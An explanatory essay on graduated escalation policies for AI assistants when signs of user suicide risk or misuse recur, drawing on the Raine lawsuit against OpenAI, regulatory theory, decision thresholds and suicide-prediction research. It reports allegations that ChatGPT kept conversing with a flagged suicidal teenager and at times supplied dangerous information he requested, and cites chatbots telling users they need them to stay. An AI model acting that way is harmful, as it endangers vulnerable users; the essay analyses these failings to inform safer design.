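# Graduated escalation policies for AI assistants facing repeated signs of user risk

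## What a graduated escalation policy is

A graduated escalation policy is a rule for how an AI assistant and the company running it should change their response when signs of danger recur, whether in one conversation or over months of an account's history. The signs may suggest that the user is at risk or that the user may harm others. The policy sets out responses from mild to severe, the conditions for moving to a more severe response, and the conditions for returning to a milder one. A lawsuit over the death of a teenager who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows what each part does and what can happen when one is missing.

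### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. The account in their *First Amended Complaint* consists of allegations, and OpenAI contests the case.

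The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in their son's conversations for how likely it was to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. Between September 2024 and the day he died, they say, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from one conversation for use in later ones, held his age and his statement that the chatbot was his "primary lifeline", by the parents' account.

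The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with their son. ChatGPT often responded to his talk of suicide by suggesting he reach out for help or by giving crisis resources, but then carried on, at times supplying dangerous information he had asked for. The conversation also continued when he told it in March that he had attempted suicide. On the morning of his death, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which his parents say the moderation software scored at 0% for self-harm.

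OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint included selected portions of his chats that needed more context, and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal.

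In both accounts, ChatGPT repeatedly pointed the boy towards help. But even a hundred referrals are the same response repeated, and by the parents' account, ChatGPT never gave a stronger one. An escalation policy has to settle in advance questions such as whether a stronger response should follow, and after which message.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen M. Murphy, granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine suit among them. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit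 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to the stricter standards of product liability law, or a service, as the company argues. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

### The parts of a policy

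A *risk signal* is something a user writes or does that raises the estimated chance of serious harm to the user or to someone else. A message about wanting to die is an obvious example, but a change in behaviour can also be a signal. The Raines allege that by March 2025 their son was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. A *false alarm* is a risk signal raised about a user who is not in fact at risk. A nurse who asks about lethal doses may set one off, as may a novelist working on a death scene.

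A *step* is one level of response, and a *trigger* is the condition that moves a user from one step to another. The figures alleged in the *First Amended Complaint* show how much the choice of trigger matters. Over about seven months, a trigger set at a score of 90% would have fired 23 times, one set at 50% would have fired 181 times, and one that counted any flag would have fired 377 times. A trigger can also depend on frequency. For example, a hypothetical rule could send an account to a human reviewer once the software flags ten messages in a week. On the alleged figures, that rule would not have fired in December, when the weekly count was two or three, but would have fired by April.

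That last rule needs a *record* of earlier signals and the steps the company has already taken. An ordinary content filter responds to the latest message, while an *escalation policy* responds to the history of risk signals, which it can't do without a record. For example, a rule based only on the photograph's alleged score of 0% would have treated it as harmless, although the Raines say the software had been flagging their son's messages every week since at least December. They also say that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so even 20 flags a week would be easy for a person or program to miss when looking at one stretch of conversation. It is difficult to decide what a record should hold and for how long. OpenAI's current approach includes "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier safety-relevant context that ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

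*Stepping down* means returning to a milder response after risk has fallen or a set time has passed. Without it, responses could only become stricter, and one bad week would determine how the assistant treats someone for years. An appeal, by contrast, corrects a step the company should never have taken. Someone who was in crisis in March and has recovered by August has no mistake to appeal, but still has a good claim to ordinary treatment.

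The steps themselves are of four kinds:

- A *warning* tells the user that they may have broken a rule and what may follow.
- *Friction* slows or narrows the exchange without removing access, as a check-in question or a pause does.
- A *handoff* brings in another person or service, such as a helpline, a trusted contact, a human reviewer or the police.
- An *account limit* is a restriction attached to the account, anywhere from stricter filters to suspension or closure.

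These four kinds of step do not line up neatly from mild to severe. Giving someone a helpline number and sending the police to their door are both handoffs, but the helpline number is about the mildest step there is, since it leaves the person to make the call. A policy therefore has to rank particular steps rather than the four kinds.

Not every proposed policy is graduated. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically whenever suicide or self-harm methods come up. This policy has one trigger and one step, and it doesn't require keeping a record. A graduated policy starts with milder steps and reserves stronger ones for stronger evidence, so a false alarm has little effect on the user.

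### The model, the product and the staff

Three different actors can escalate, and they differ in the information they have and the actions they can take. The instruction "the assistant should escalate" leaves unclear which of them should act.

The *model* is the trained system that writes the replies. It works from the text of the current conversation and whatever the surrounding software supplies from earlier ones. Within those limits, it can interpret what a user means more fully than any other part of the system. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request which looks ordinary alone may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The company says it trains ChatGPT to pick up warning signs that emerge over a conversation and to respond by de-escalating, refusing to give harmful details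 or steering towards safer alternatives. These responses change only what the model writes. It cannot telephone anyone or restrict an account unless its developer gives it tools to do so.

The developer's instructions also limit what an assistant can do. The Raines allege that until May 2024 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. They say the company then replaced that rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". If they are right, OpenAI had ruled out ending the conversation, whatever the signals, before their son ever wrote about suicide. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a statement quoted by AP (2025), that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". This technical limit is a problem for any policy that responds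 to repeated signs of risk, because those signs accumulate in long interactions.

The *product* is the software around the model. It includes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories, usually with a score), the banners a user sees, account settings, and the routing that decides which model answers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists among the company's detection tools classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones. This software can run on every message from every account and combine the results with facts that may never reach the model, such as the user's age, hours of use or number of past flags. It can then show a helpline banner, block an output, or pass the conversation to another model. In September 2025, AP reported, OpenAI said it would try to redirect the most distressing conversations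 to more capable models, and would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and be notified when the system detected acute distress.

Automated scoring can cover more material, but it tends to miss context. A score doesn't include a reason, and a classifier that scores items one at a time ignores what came before. The Raines allege that OpenAI's technology could also analyse whole conversations for patterns, and that the company already had software that refused requests for copyrighted text and blocked certain images. They argue that OpenAI had the means to intervene and chose not to use them for suicide and self-harm.

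The *staff* are the people who review what the software sends them. At OpenAI, a team may read flagged content and decide how to respond, with measures that include warning the user and limiting or ending access. The company says it weighs the severity of a violation and any past or repeat violations, and it lets users appeal. A reviewer can follow an account's history over months, notice that a frightening message is a song lyric, and consult a colleague. Reviewers can also contact people outside the company, so decisions about calling the police naturally fall to them. But they are slower than software and depend on it to find cases. By OpenAI's count, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026, and no team can read all their conversations. Staff mostly see what a classifier flags or another user reports, so triggers set in the product largely determine which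 cases they review.

A program generated the 377 flags, so they do not establish that anyone at OpenAI read the messages. The figure alone also does not show whether the failure, if there was one, lay with the model's replies, with a product that counted flags but did not act on them, or with a review team that never received the case. According to the parents, the number of flagged messages rose for months while the model kept replying much as before, and no rule required its replies to change as the count rose. A written policy therefore has to name the actor responsible for each step and specify what that actor passes to the next.

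### Distress and misuse

*Distress* is risk that falls mainly on the user, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a delusional episode. *Misuse* is use of the assistant that breaks its rules and threatens other people, such as asking for help in planning a shooting. In lawsuits reported by Michigan Public (2026), families of people killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and negligently failed to tell the authorities.

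Companies sometimes use "misuse" more broadly. OpenAI's court filing in response to the Raines named "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes of their son's death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. In that legal sense, misuse covers any use that isn't permitted or intended, which can include a suicidal teenager's. But the danger in his case was to himself, and a policy that treated him like someone planning an attack would address the wrong problem. Some users are in distress and may also be a threat to others, such as a person in a delusional episode who comes to believe that a neighbour is persecuting them and begins to talk about hurting that neighbour.

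Each kind of risk has an older model of escalation. Online platforms often use a strike system, in which penalties grow heavier as recorded violations, or *strikes*, add up. A first offence may bring a warning, and a later one may lead to the loss of the account. In medicine, *stepped care* starts most patients on the least intensive effective treatment and moves those who do not improve to a more intensive one. Patients move up because their current treatment has failed, so unlike users in a strike system, they can reach the highest step without having done anything wrong.

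## The argument for responding by degrees, to distress and to misuse

Strike systems and stepped care both start with a mild response. The reasons for doing so come mostly from business regulation, the study of shared forests and irrigation canals, and the rationing of psychotherapy.

### Where the idea comes from

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents the idea as a pyramid. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade a firm to comply. If the firm keeps refusing, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and, at the tip, permanent loss of its licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, it gets milder treatment again.

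They built the pyramid this way because firms, and the people inside them, have mixed motives. Some managers will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Others are trying to do right, and a regulator who starts with punishment insults them and loses their good will. The book also explains why a range of sanctions is better than a single drastic one. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. An AI company that can only close accounts has much the same problem.

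The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found a similar pattern among farmers and villagers who had devised their own rules. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines that had managed shared water, pasture or forest for generations. The first penalties for breaking the rules were "surprisingly low", but they rose for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, a chapter for a 2008 conference, Ostrom recalled being puzzled by the low first penalties, since the economics of crime held that a penalty must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. She came to see the first penalty as a way of showing the offender that somebody had noticed, that others would probably be caught too, and that the neighbours still trusted him.

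It is less certain that graduated penalties are the reason these communities lasted. Ostrom called her principles speculative and would not claim that they were necessary. In a laboratory game about a shared resource, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) found that graduated penalties worked better than strict ones in the long term. Zosh and colleagues, in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions*, got a more mixed result from a computer simulation. Graduated fines emerged only when a planner could not redistribute the money and the simulated people made decisions by similarity. When the planner could redistribute it, draconian fines emerged instead. When the simulated people voted for representatives, they managed the resource fairly well without graduated fines.

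In stepped care, the first treatment should be the least restrictive one likely to work. "Restrictive" can refer to the cost and inconvenience to the patient, but in public health services it usually refers to the demand on therapists' time, because there are too few therapists. That reason applies only partly to an AI company. Reviewers are scarce, but showing a helpline number costs almost nothing, so the case for mild automated steps has to rest on something other than saving resources.

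### The premises and their weak points

The argument for an escalation policy has four premises:

- Recurrence carries information.
- Strong responses do more damage than mild ones when they are mistaken.
- Mild responses are enough for most people.
- Stronger responses help where milder ones have failed.

In Ostrom's account, villagers can treat a single breach of a rule as an error or the result of a terrible season, and become stricter only with people who keep breaking it. Similarly, one message about wanting to die might be a lyric or a bad joke, but a tenth within a fortnight is harder to explain that way. But repeated signals can share an innocent cause. A crime writer may set off the same classifier every working day, and the fortieth flag then adds almost no evidence to the first. Ostrom's villagers also knew whose harvest had failed, whereas a reviewer at an AI company may know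 only what the user has typed. Inferring greater risk from repetition is safest when the signals differ from one another or grow worse, and counting them is a poor substitute for estimating the probability of harm.

In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, Braithwaite (2018) cautions against mistaken responses with an extreme case, in which British police in 2005 shot an innocent Brazilian man whom they suspected of planning a terrorist attack. Smaller mistakes also do harm. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an auditor who accuses an honest taxpayer of cheating when he has only misread a rule. From then on, the taxpayer only wants to beat the auditor. By comparison, a user who gets a helpline number by mistake loses a few seconds.

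Even so, a company sends mild responses to far more people, so small harms add up, and users who see the same banner every week may stop reading it. The premise also omits the opposite error of responding too mildly, such as giving a helpline number to someone who needed an ambulance, which may be the worst mistake of all.

Research on business regulation gives some support to the claim that mild responses are enough for most people. In fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite found that even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, managers often agreed to expensive changes because the law required them or because the inspector had convinced them. The claim is harder to check for users in distress. Most users who see a helpline number and come to no harm were never in danger, so counting good outcomes would treat false alarms as successes.

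The obvious objection to responding to misuse by degrees is that warnings without penalties invite exploitation. Someone who wants help with an attack can treat each warning as another chance to try, and can learn from it roughly where the filter sits. Langbein and Kerwin showed a similar problem in regulation, where a firm can gain by delaying compliance if nothing gets worse while it bargains. In response, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed moving a firm up the enforcement pyramid when it delays. An AI company can do the same if it records warnings and can keep banned users from opening new accounts. It can also refuse the dangerous material at every step, so that each attempt gives the user little beyond knowledge of the filter.

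The last premise is the weakest. A clinic that moves a patient up a step can choose a treatment that trials have found effective, but a company that moves a user up may only be choosing something more severe. Braithwaite holds that punishment provokes defiance more often than it deters. His *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) also narrowed an earlier claim that fearsome sanctions at the top of the pyramid help keep most cases at the level of persuasion. Research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues had found that nonviolent civilian resistance to regimes was twice as likely to succeed as armed resistance, and Braithwaite took this to refute the claim as a general theory.

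When a mild response keeps failing, that is still a reason to try something different. In the Raine case, it is hard to see what one more referral would have added. But only evidence about the specific next step can show that it would work better.

### When the first signal is grave

All four premises assume that there will be a second chance to respond, but some people die at their first suicide attempt. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* examines these deaths using Thailand's national surveillance data. A policy that waits for a pattern before escalating will miss anyone who sends only one message.

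The older traditions all allow a strong first response in some cases. Ostrom describes a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when one farmer could have badly harmed the others by breaking the dikes. Every adult man patrolled the dikes every night, and the guards were watched too. In medicine, a clinician can send a patient straight to intensive treatment if there is good reason to expect the mild one to fail, and stepped care suits conditions in which starting too low does no lasting damage. Braithwaite presumes that the response even to serious crimes should begin with dialogue, but he accepts that the authorities may have to lock up a violent first offender who vows to pursue the victim and kill her.

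An escalation policy needs an exception for a grave first signal. The assistant should go straight to the step that the evidence supports, even if it is the highest one and the user has no earlier signs of risk on record. Signs of gravity would include a stated intention, a named target, a method within reach and a planned time.

The 2005 shooting is a warning about this exception too, since those officers also believed they could not wait. Braithwaite concludes from it that officials should always consider the milder options, however quickly. An AI company has an advantage here because it can take many of its steps at the same time, so it can skip to a strong step without abandoning the mild ones. For example, the assistant can keep talking to the user while a reviewer reads the conversation.

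### A threshold for each step

The exception looks less like a special case once each step has a threshold, a probability of risk above which the step is worth taking. The idea comes from medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer and extends it from treatment to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the standard problem, in which a patient has a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. The threshold is the probability of infection at which the expected benefit of antibiotics equals the expected harm, and the doctor should treat only above it.

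The same reasoning works for a user who may or may not be at risk. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the rule to act when p is greater than C/(B + C). *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/C), which shows that only the ratio of benefit to cost matters. Benefit and cost can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

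In an invented example, showing crisis information does 1 unit of harm if the person doesn't need it and 50 units of good if they do. Showing it is therefore justified when the probability of need is above 1/51, or about 2%. Alerting a relative does 100 units of good if the danger is real, but a false alarm does 30 units of harm because it exposes private conversations and may damage a family. The threshold for an alert is therefore 30/130, or about 23%. If the estimated risk is 5%, the assistant should show the crisis information, but no one should alert a relative.

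A company might accept many false alarms for one step and very few for another. Suppose software flags 10,000 users, of whom 2%, or 200, are really at risk. Giving crisis information to everyone flagged brings a benefit of 10,000 and a harm of 9,800, so it is just worthwhile. Alerting all their relatives brings a benefit of 20,000 but a harm of 294,000.

These thresholds apply when the alternative is doing nothing, but the choice is often between a mild step and a strong one. If crisis information would already secure 50 of the 100 units of benefit, alerting a relative instead adds only 50, at an extra cost of 29. The threshold for choosing the stronger step is then 29/79, or about 37%. But if the user has already ignored the crisis information several times, showing it again may add nothing, and the threshold for alerting a relative falls back to 23%. So a failed mild step can justify a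 stronger one even if the estimated risk hasn't changed. A grave first message also justifies a stronger step, because it raises the probability past every threshold at once. Delay matters too, because acting tomorrow won't help someone who means to die tonight.

Suicide prevention can be cost-effective even when few of the patients flagged as at risk would attempt suicide. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic study of primary care in the United States. In the study, making a safety plan with each flagged patient and following up by telephone was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of them would otherwise attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, had higher thresholds of 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths.

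When 0.8% of a model's warnings are correct, more than 99 of every 100 people contacted would not have attempted suicide. Critics of prediction models consider such a low rate disqualifying, but *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* rejects the criticism because predicting a rare outcome always produces many false alarms. A better test is net benefit, which counts the true cases and subtracts the false alarms, weighting each false alarm by its harm relative to the benefit of reaching a true case. An intervention can also fail that test for every patient, and then no threshold makes it worth using.

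Those American figures come from cost-effectiveness studies of clinical care. A false alarm that reaches a user's mother does a different kind of harm, which nobody has a good way to measure. The clinical figures support cheap, private steps at low probabilities, but they give little guidance on when to tell someone's family.

### One set of steps or two

Responding by degrees works for both distress and misuse, but the two should be on separate scales. Penalties assume that the user is choosing how to act, and they aim to change that choice. Care responds to what the user needs, whether or not the user chose anything.

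If a suicidal user asks about methods for the third time in a month, a strike system counts a third violation, and the user may lose the account. That threat works on people who are weighing consequences, but it may only teach this user to ask less openly. Under stepped care, the third request means that earlier offers of help haven't worked, so the user should get more help, perhaps from a person. Either system would withhold the method, since that requires no judgement about blame.

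Suppose a man writes, over several nights, about stabbing his brother-in-law, whom he names. The thoughts may horrify him, or they may be part of a delusion or a plan. Caring for the man does not directly protect his brother-in-law, and penalizing him does little more. Closing his account stops the assistant from helping with an attack, but it also stops the company from seeing what he is thinking. The policy therefore needs a further kind of step to protect other people, such as a call to the police. Ayres and Braithwaite include something like this in their pyramid. When neither appeals nor threats change a firm's behavior, the regulator stops trying to influence it and takes away its ability to do harm.

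Both systems work badly for a novelist writing about a poisoning. Under the misuse system, she collects strikes until she loses her account. Under the distress system, she gets more and more check-in questions until someone phones her husband. She doesn't need care and has done nothing wrong, so the right response to her fortieth flag is to lower the estimate of risk. If she asks for a working poison recipe, the assistant should refuse that detail, as it would for anyone, and keep helping with the chapter.

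The best argument for using one system for both distress and misuse is that a company often can't tell at the start which kind of user it has. If it had to choose between two systems on the first evening, it could choose the wrong one, and two separate teams might each hold half the evidence about the man and his brother-in-law. Ayres and Braithwaite designed their pyramid so that a regulator would not have to know a firm's motive in advance. The regulator persuades well-meaning firms, deters calculating ones, advises incompetent ones and disables the rest. Braithwaite later argued that support should rise with sanctions, so that a repeat offender gets more help at every stage, including the last.

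The best argument for having separate systems for distress and misuse comes from the threshold rule, which assumes that B is positive, meaning that the step does some good when the risk is real. Closing the account of someone planning an attack probably meets that condition. Closing the account of a suicidal teenager may leave him worse off. If it does, no probability of risk, however high, can justify it. Account closure then belongs near the top of the misuse scale but nowhere on the distress scale, so no single ranking can be right for both. Separate systems are also fairer, because a strike records wrongdoing and being ill is not an offence.

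The case for two separate scales of response, one for distress and one for misuse, is stronger, provided that they share their early stages. Uncertainty about motive is a good reason to keep one record, have one set of people read it, and start unclear cases with responses that suit either kind of user, such as asking what is going on and refusing to give dangerous details, but not to penalize people in distress. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* offers a precedent by setting a pyramid of supports beside the pyramid of sanctions, although his supports are meant to build on a firm's strengths and have little to do with firms in crisis.

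A user can then be on both scales at once, as the man with the brother-in-law probably should be. The scales will sometimes conflict, since care may call for keeping the conversation open when the rules on misuse call for ending it. In most such cases the company can limit what the assistant will help with and still let the person talk.

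## How repeated signals add up, and what is remembered

A company that uses thresholds, such as 2% for showing crisis information or 23% for alerting a relative, must estimate the probability that the user is at risk. Its evidence is a series of flags, many of them wrong. It has to work out how much each new flag should raise the estimate and how long an old one should count. It also has to decide what to record about people who may have been at the lowest point of their lives.

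### From one flag to two

Bayes' rule describes how to combine repeated signals. The calculation starts with the base rate, the share of all users who are at risk, expressed as odds. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often that evidence appears among users at risk as among everyone else.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, but warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved. Using that estimate as the base rate, suppose a hypothetical detector flags 80% of those users and 1% of everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80.

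Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,200 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500. A flagged user therefore has only about an 11% chance of being at risk, even though the detector classifies 99% of users correctly. Across ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the detector would raise about 9 million false alarms and 1.1 million correct flags a week.

The detector then runs again on new messages from the flagged users. If the second result is independent of the first, a user flagged by mistake once is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by mistake again. Under that assumption, the detector flags 960 of the 1,200 users at risk and about 100 of the others. The odds that a user flagged twice is at risk are 0.0015 × 80 × 80, or about 9.6 to 1, so the probability rises to 91%.

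Repeated flags may not be independent. A crime writer's flags, for example, all share one innocent cause. Suppose that, after a first flag, 90% of users who are at risk get a second one, but so do 30% of users who were flagged by mistake. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the user is at risk from 11% to only 26.5%.

After one flag, the company should show crisis information but not alert relatives. The threshold for alerting a relative is a 23% probability that the risk is real, or 37% if crisis information might still help. Two independent flags raise the probability far above both thresholds, but two overlapping flags leave it barely above 23% and below 37%. Whether to alert a relative therefore depends almost entirely on how much new information the second flag adds. The company can't tell this from the flag itself, but it can find out by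 having reviewers sort a sample of twice-flagged accounts into real cases and false alarms.

A clean result lowers the probability that a user is at risk. The invented detector gives a clean result to 20% of users at risk and 99% of the others, so an independent clean result after one flag would lower the probability from 11% to about 2.4%. This applies only if the user has written something for the detector to check, so silence after a flag doesn't count as a clean result.

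### Counting flags and letting them fade

The simplest record is a count of flags, but people who write more collect more of them. If one message in a thousand is falsely flagged, someone who sends 20 messages a week gets about one false flag a year, while someone who sends 650 a day, the rate at which the Raines allege their son messaged ChatGPT, gets four or five a week. Dividing the count by the number of messages helps, but it also lowers the result for a teenager who spends hours doing homework with the assistant, even if he shows just as many warning signs.

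A count also treats ten flags from one terrible night the same as ten spread over ten weeks. The night may be an emergency, but it is one event, and its ten flags mostly repeat the same information.

A decaying score deals with part of this. Each day, the software multiplies yesterday's score by a number d between 0 and 1, then adds a weight w for any new signals:

S(t) = d × S(t−1) + w(t)

With d at 0, the score reflects only today. With d at 1, it is a plain running total and never falls. Values in between make old signals fade at different speeds:

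| Daily d | Time for a signal to halve | Share left after 30 days | Level that a steady signal of 1 a day approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 days | 4% | 10 |
| 0.98 | 34 days | 55% | 50 |
| 1 | never | 100% | no limit |

The last column shows the risk of setting d and the trigger separately. If a novelist sets off one weak signal every working day, their score will level off well below a trigger of 20 when d is 0.9, but will pass it within weeks when d is 0.98.

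Even with decay, one bad night can score higher than a longer run of flagged evenings. With d at 0.9, ten flags in one evening give a score of 10, while one flag an evening for ten evenings gives 6.5. If the software counts at most one flag per evening, the scores become 1 and 6.5. This cap needs an exception for grave messages, which should trigger a response whatever the score.

The same formula can track a probability if w is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Adding weights is then equivalent to multiplying odds, and d pulls the estimate back towards the base rate. In the worked example, one flag raised the probability to 11%. With no further signals, the probability drops below the 2% threshold, and someone who mentioned suicide returns to ordinary treatment, after five days if d is 0.9 or about 26 days if d is 0.98.

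Some clinical evidence shows how fast danger fades, though it comes from psychiatric patients leaving hospital, who are at much higher risk than most chatbot users. The pooled rates in a review by Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), *Suicide risk assessment*, work out at 2,950 suicides per 100,000 patients a year in the first week after discharge, 1,132 over the first three months and 484 over the first year. The rate in the general US population is about 13. The danger falls steeply at first and then lingers, and no single value of d reproduces that pattern. Two scores would fit better, one that fades quickly and governs how the assistant behaves this week, and one that fades slowly and only makes it a little quicker to ask.

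### What detectors find in real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the study is largely a company's test of its own product.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans what the user writes and can display a banner. To check both layers, the researchers ran a separate language model as a judge four times on every conversation. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

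Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. The classifier had caught 456 others that the judge also flagged. Clinicians did not check those, but even if all of them were genuine, the classifier caught only 85% of the combined total.

The chatbot's three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. That failure looks less like neglect to someone who reads the user's three conversations together.

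In another case, a user had explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier found nothing explicit to flag, but the chatbot recognized the code from the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

To measure false alarms, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's assessments. Six were genuine cases of risk. The judge had flagged all six along with five others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct. Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how many it would miss. The sample also came from an app for people seeking mental health support, where 1% of conversations were genuine cases. If the share were 0.15%, only about 15% of flags from a judge with the same error rates would be correct.

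Limited staff time also affected the threshold for sending a conversation to the clinicians. In the first batch, from September 2025, a flag in any one of the judge's four runs was enough. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required flags in three of the four runs for the December batch. This screens out erratic flags, but four runs of one model on the same text are likely to share many of their mistakes, so three flags from that judge are much weaker evidence than three separate signals.

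In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft measured how strongly flags cluster over a conversation, though they flagged the chatbot's replies rather than the user's messages. They built detectors for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or telling users that the chatbot needs them to stay, and ran them on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had gathered the transcripts, in *DelusionEval*, from people who reported delusions and psychological harm. Once a behaviour had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to appear in the next reply.

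This clustering is evidence against treating flags as independent when adding them up. Some of it may occur because certain conversations were bad from start to finish, but the effect on a naive total is the same. The study does not establish whether signals from users cluster as strongly, or whether clusters predict harm. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using their detections to judge particular users or conversations.

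### Why a score is a poor forecast of suicide

In the worked example, 91% is the probability that a user belongs to the small group showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The probability that the same user will attempt suicide is much lower, and nobody can estimate it well for one person.

Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none. But the risk for those who reported none was 1 in 3,000, so 99.7% of the people with near-daily thoughts did not die by suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites similar results, including one that showed no statistically significant link between suicidal thoughts and later suicide among patients with mood disorders.

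In 2017 Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies and found that prediction of suicidal thoughts and behaviors had not improved in 50 years, and that any single risk factor predicted them only slightly better than chance. Combining several factors helps somewhat. In another meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues describe, 5.5% of psychiatric patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Yet 44% of the patients who died by suicide had been outside the high-risk groups.

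Statistical models also give mostly false alarms when they predict suicide. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* reports that in most models reviewed by Belsher and colleagues in 2019, a prediction of death by suicide was right 1% of the time or less. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, far below the invented detector's 80. They calculate that with a ratio of 10, a high-risk label for suicide would be right 0.1% of the time in the general population. A high-risk label for repeated self-harm would be right 66% of the time among patients already treated in hospital for self-harm, because the outcome is much more common in that group.

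Predicting suicide over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. A one-year prediction would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct one, a one-week prediction about 660, and a one-day prediction about 4,600. An AI company deciding whether to call someone tonight faces the hardest of these predictions. It also knows only what people choose to type, and between 50% and 60% of people with suicidal thoughts do not tell anyone.

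England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians in its 2022 guideline *Self-harm* (NG225) not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Clinicians should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, as the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains.

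Little research supported that advice. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included two studies, and both compared assessments by different kinds of staff, so neither could show whether assessing risk was better than not assessing it. The committee relied mostly on its own experience. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE included very little evidence and drew firm conclusions from it. Their criticism of the process is reasonable, but Spittal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prediction from a much larger body of research.

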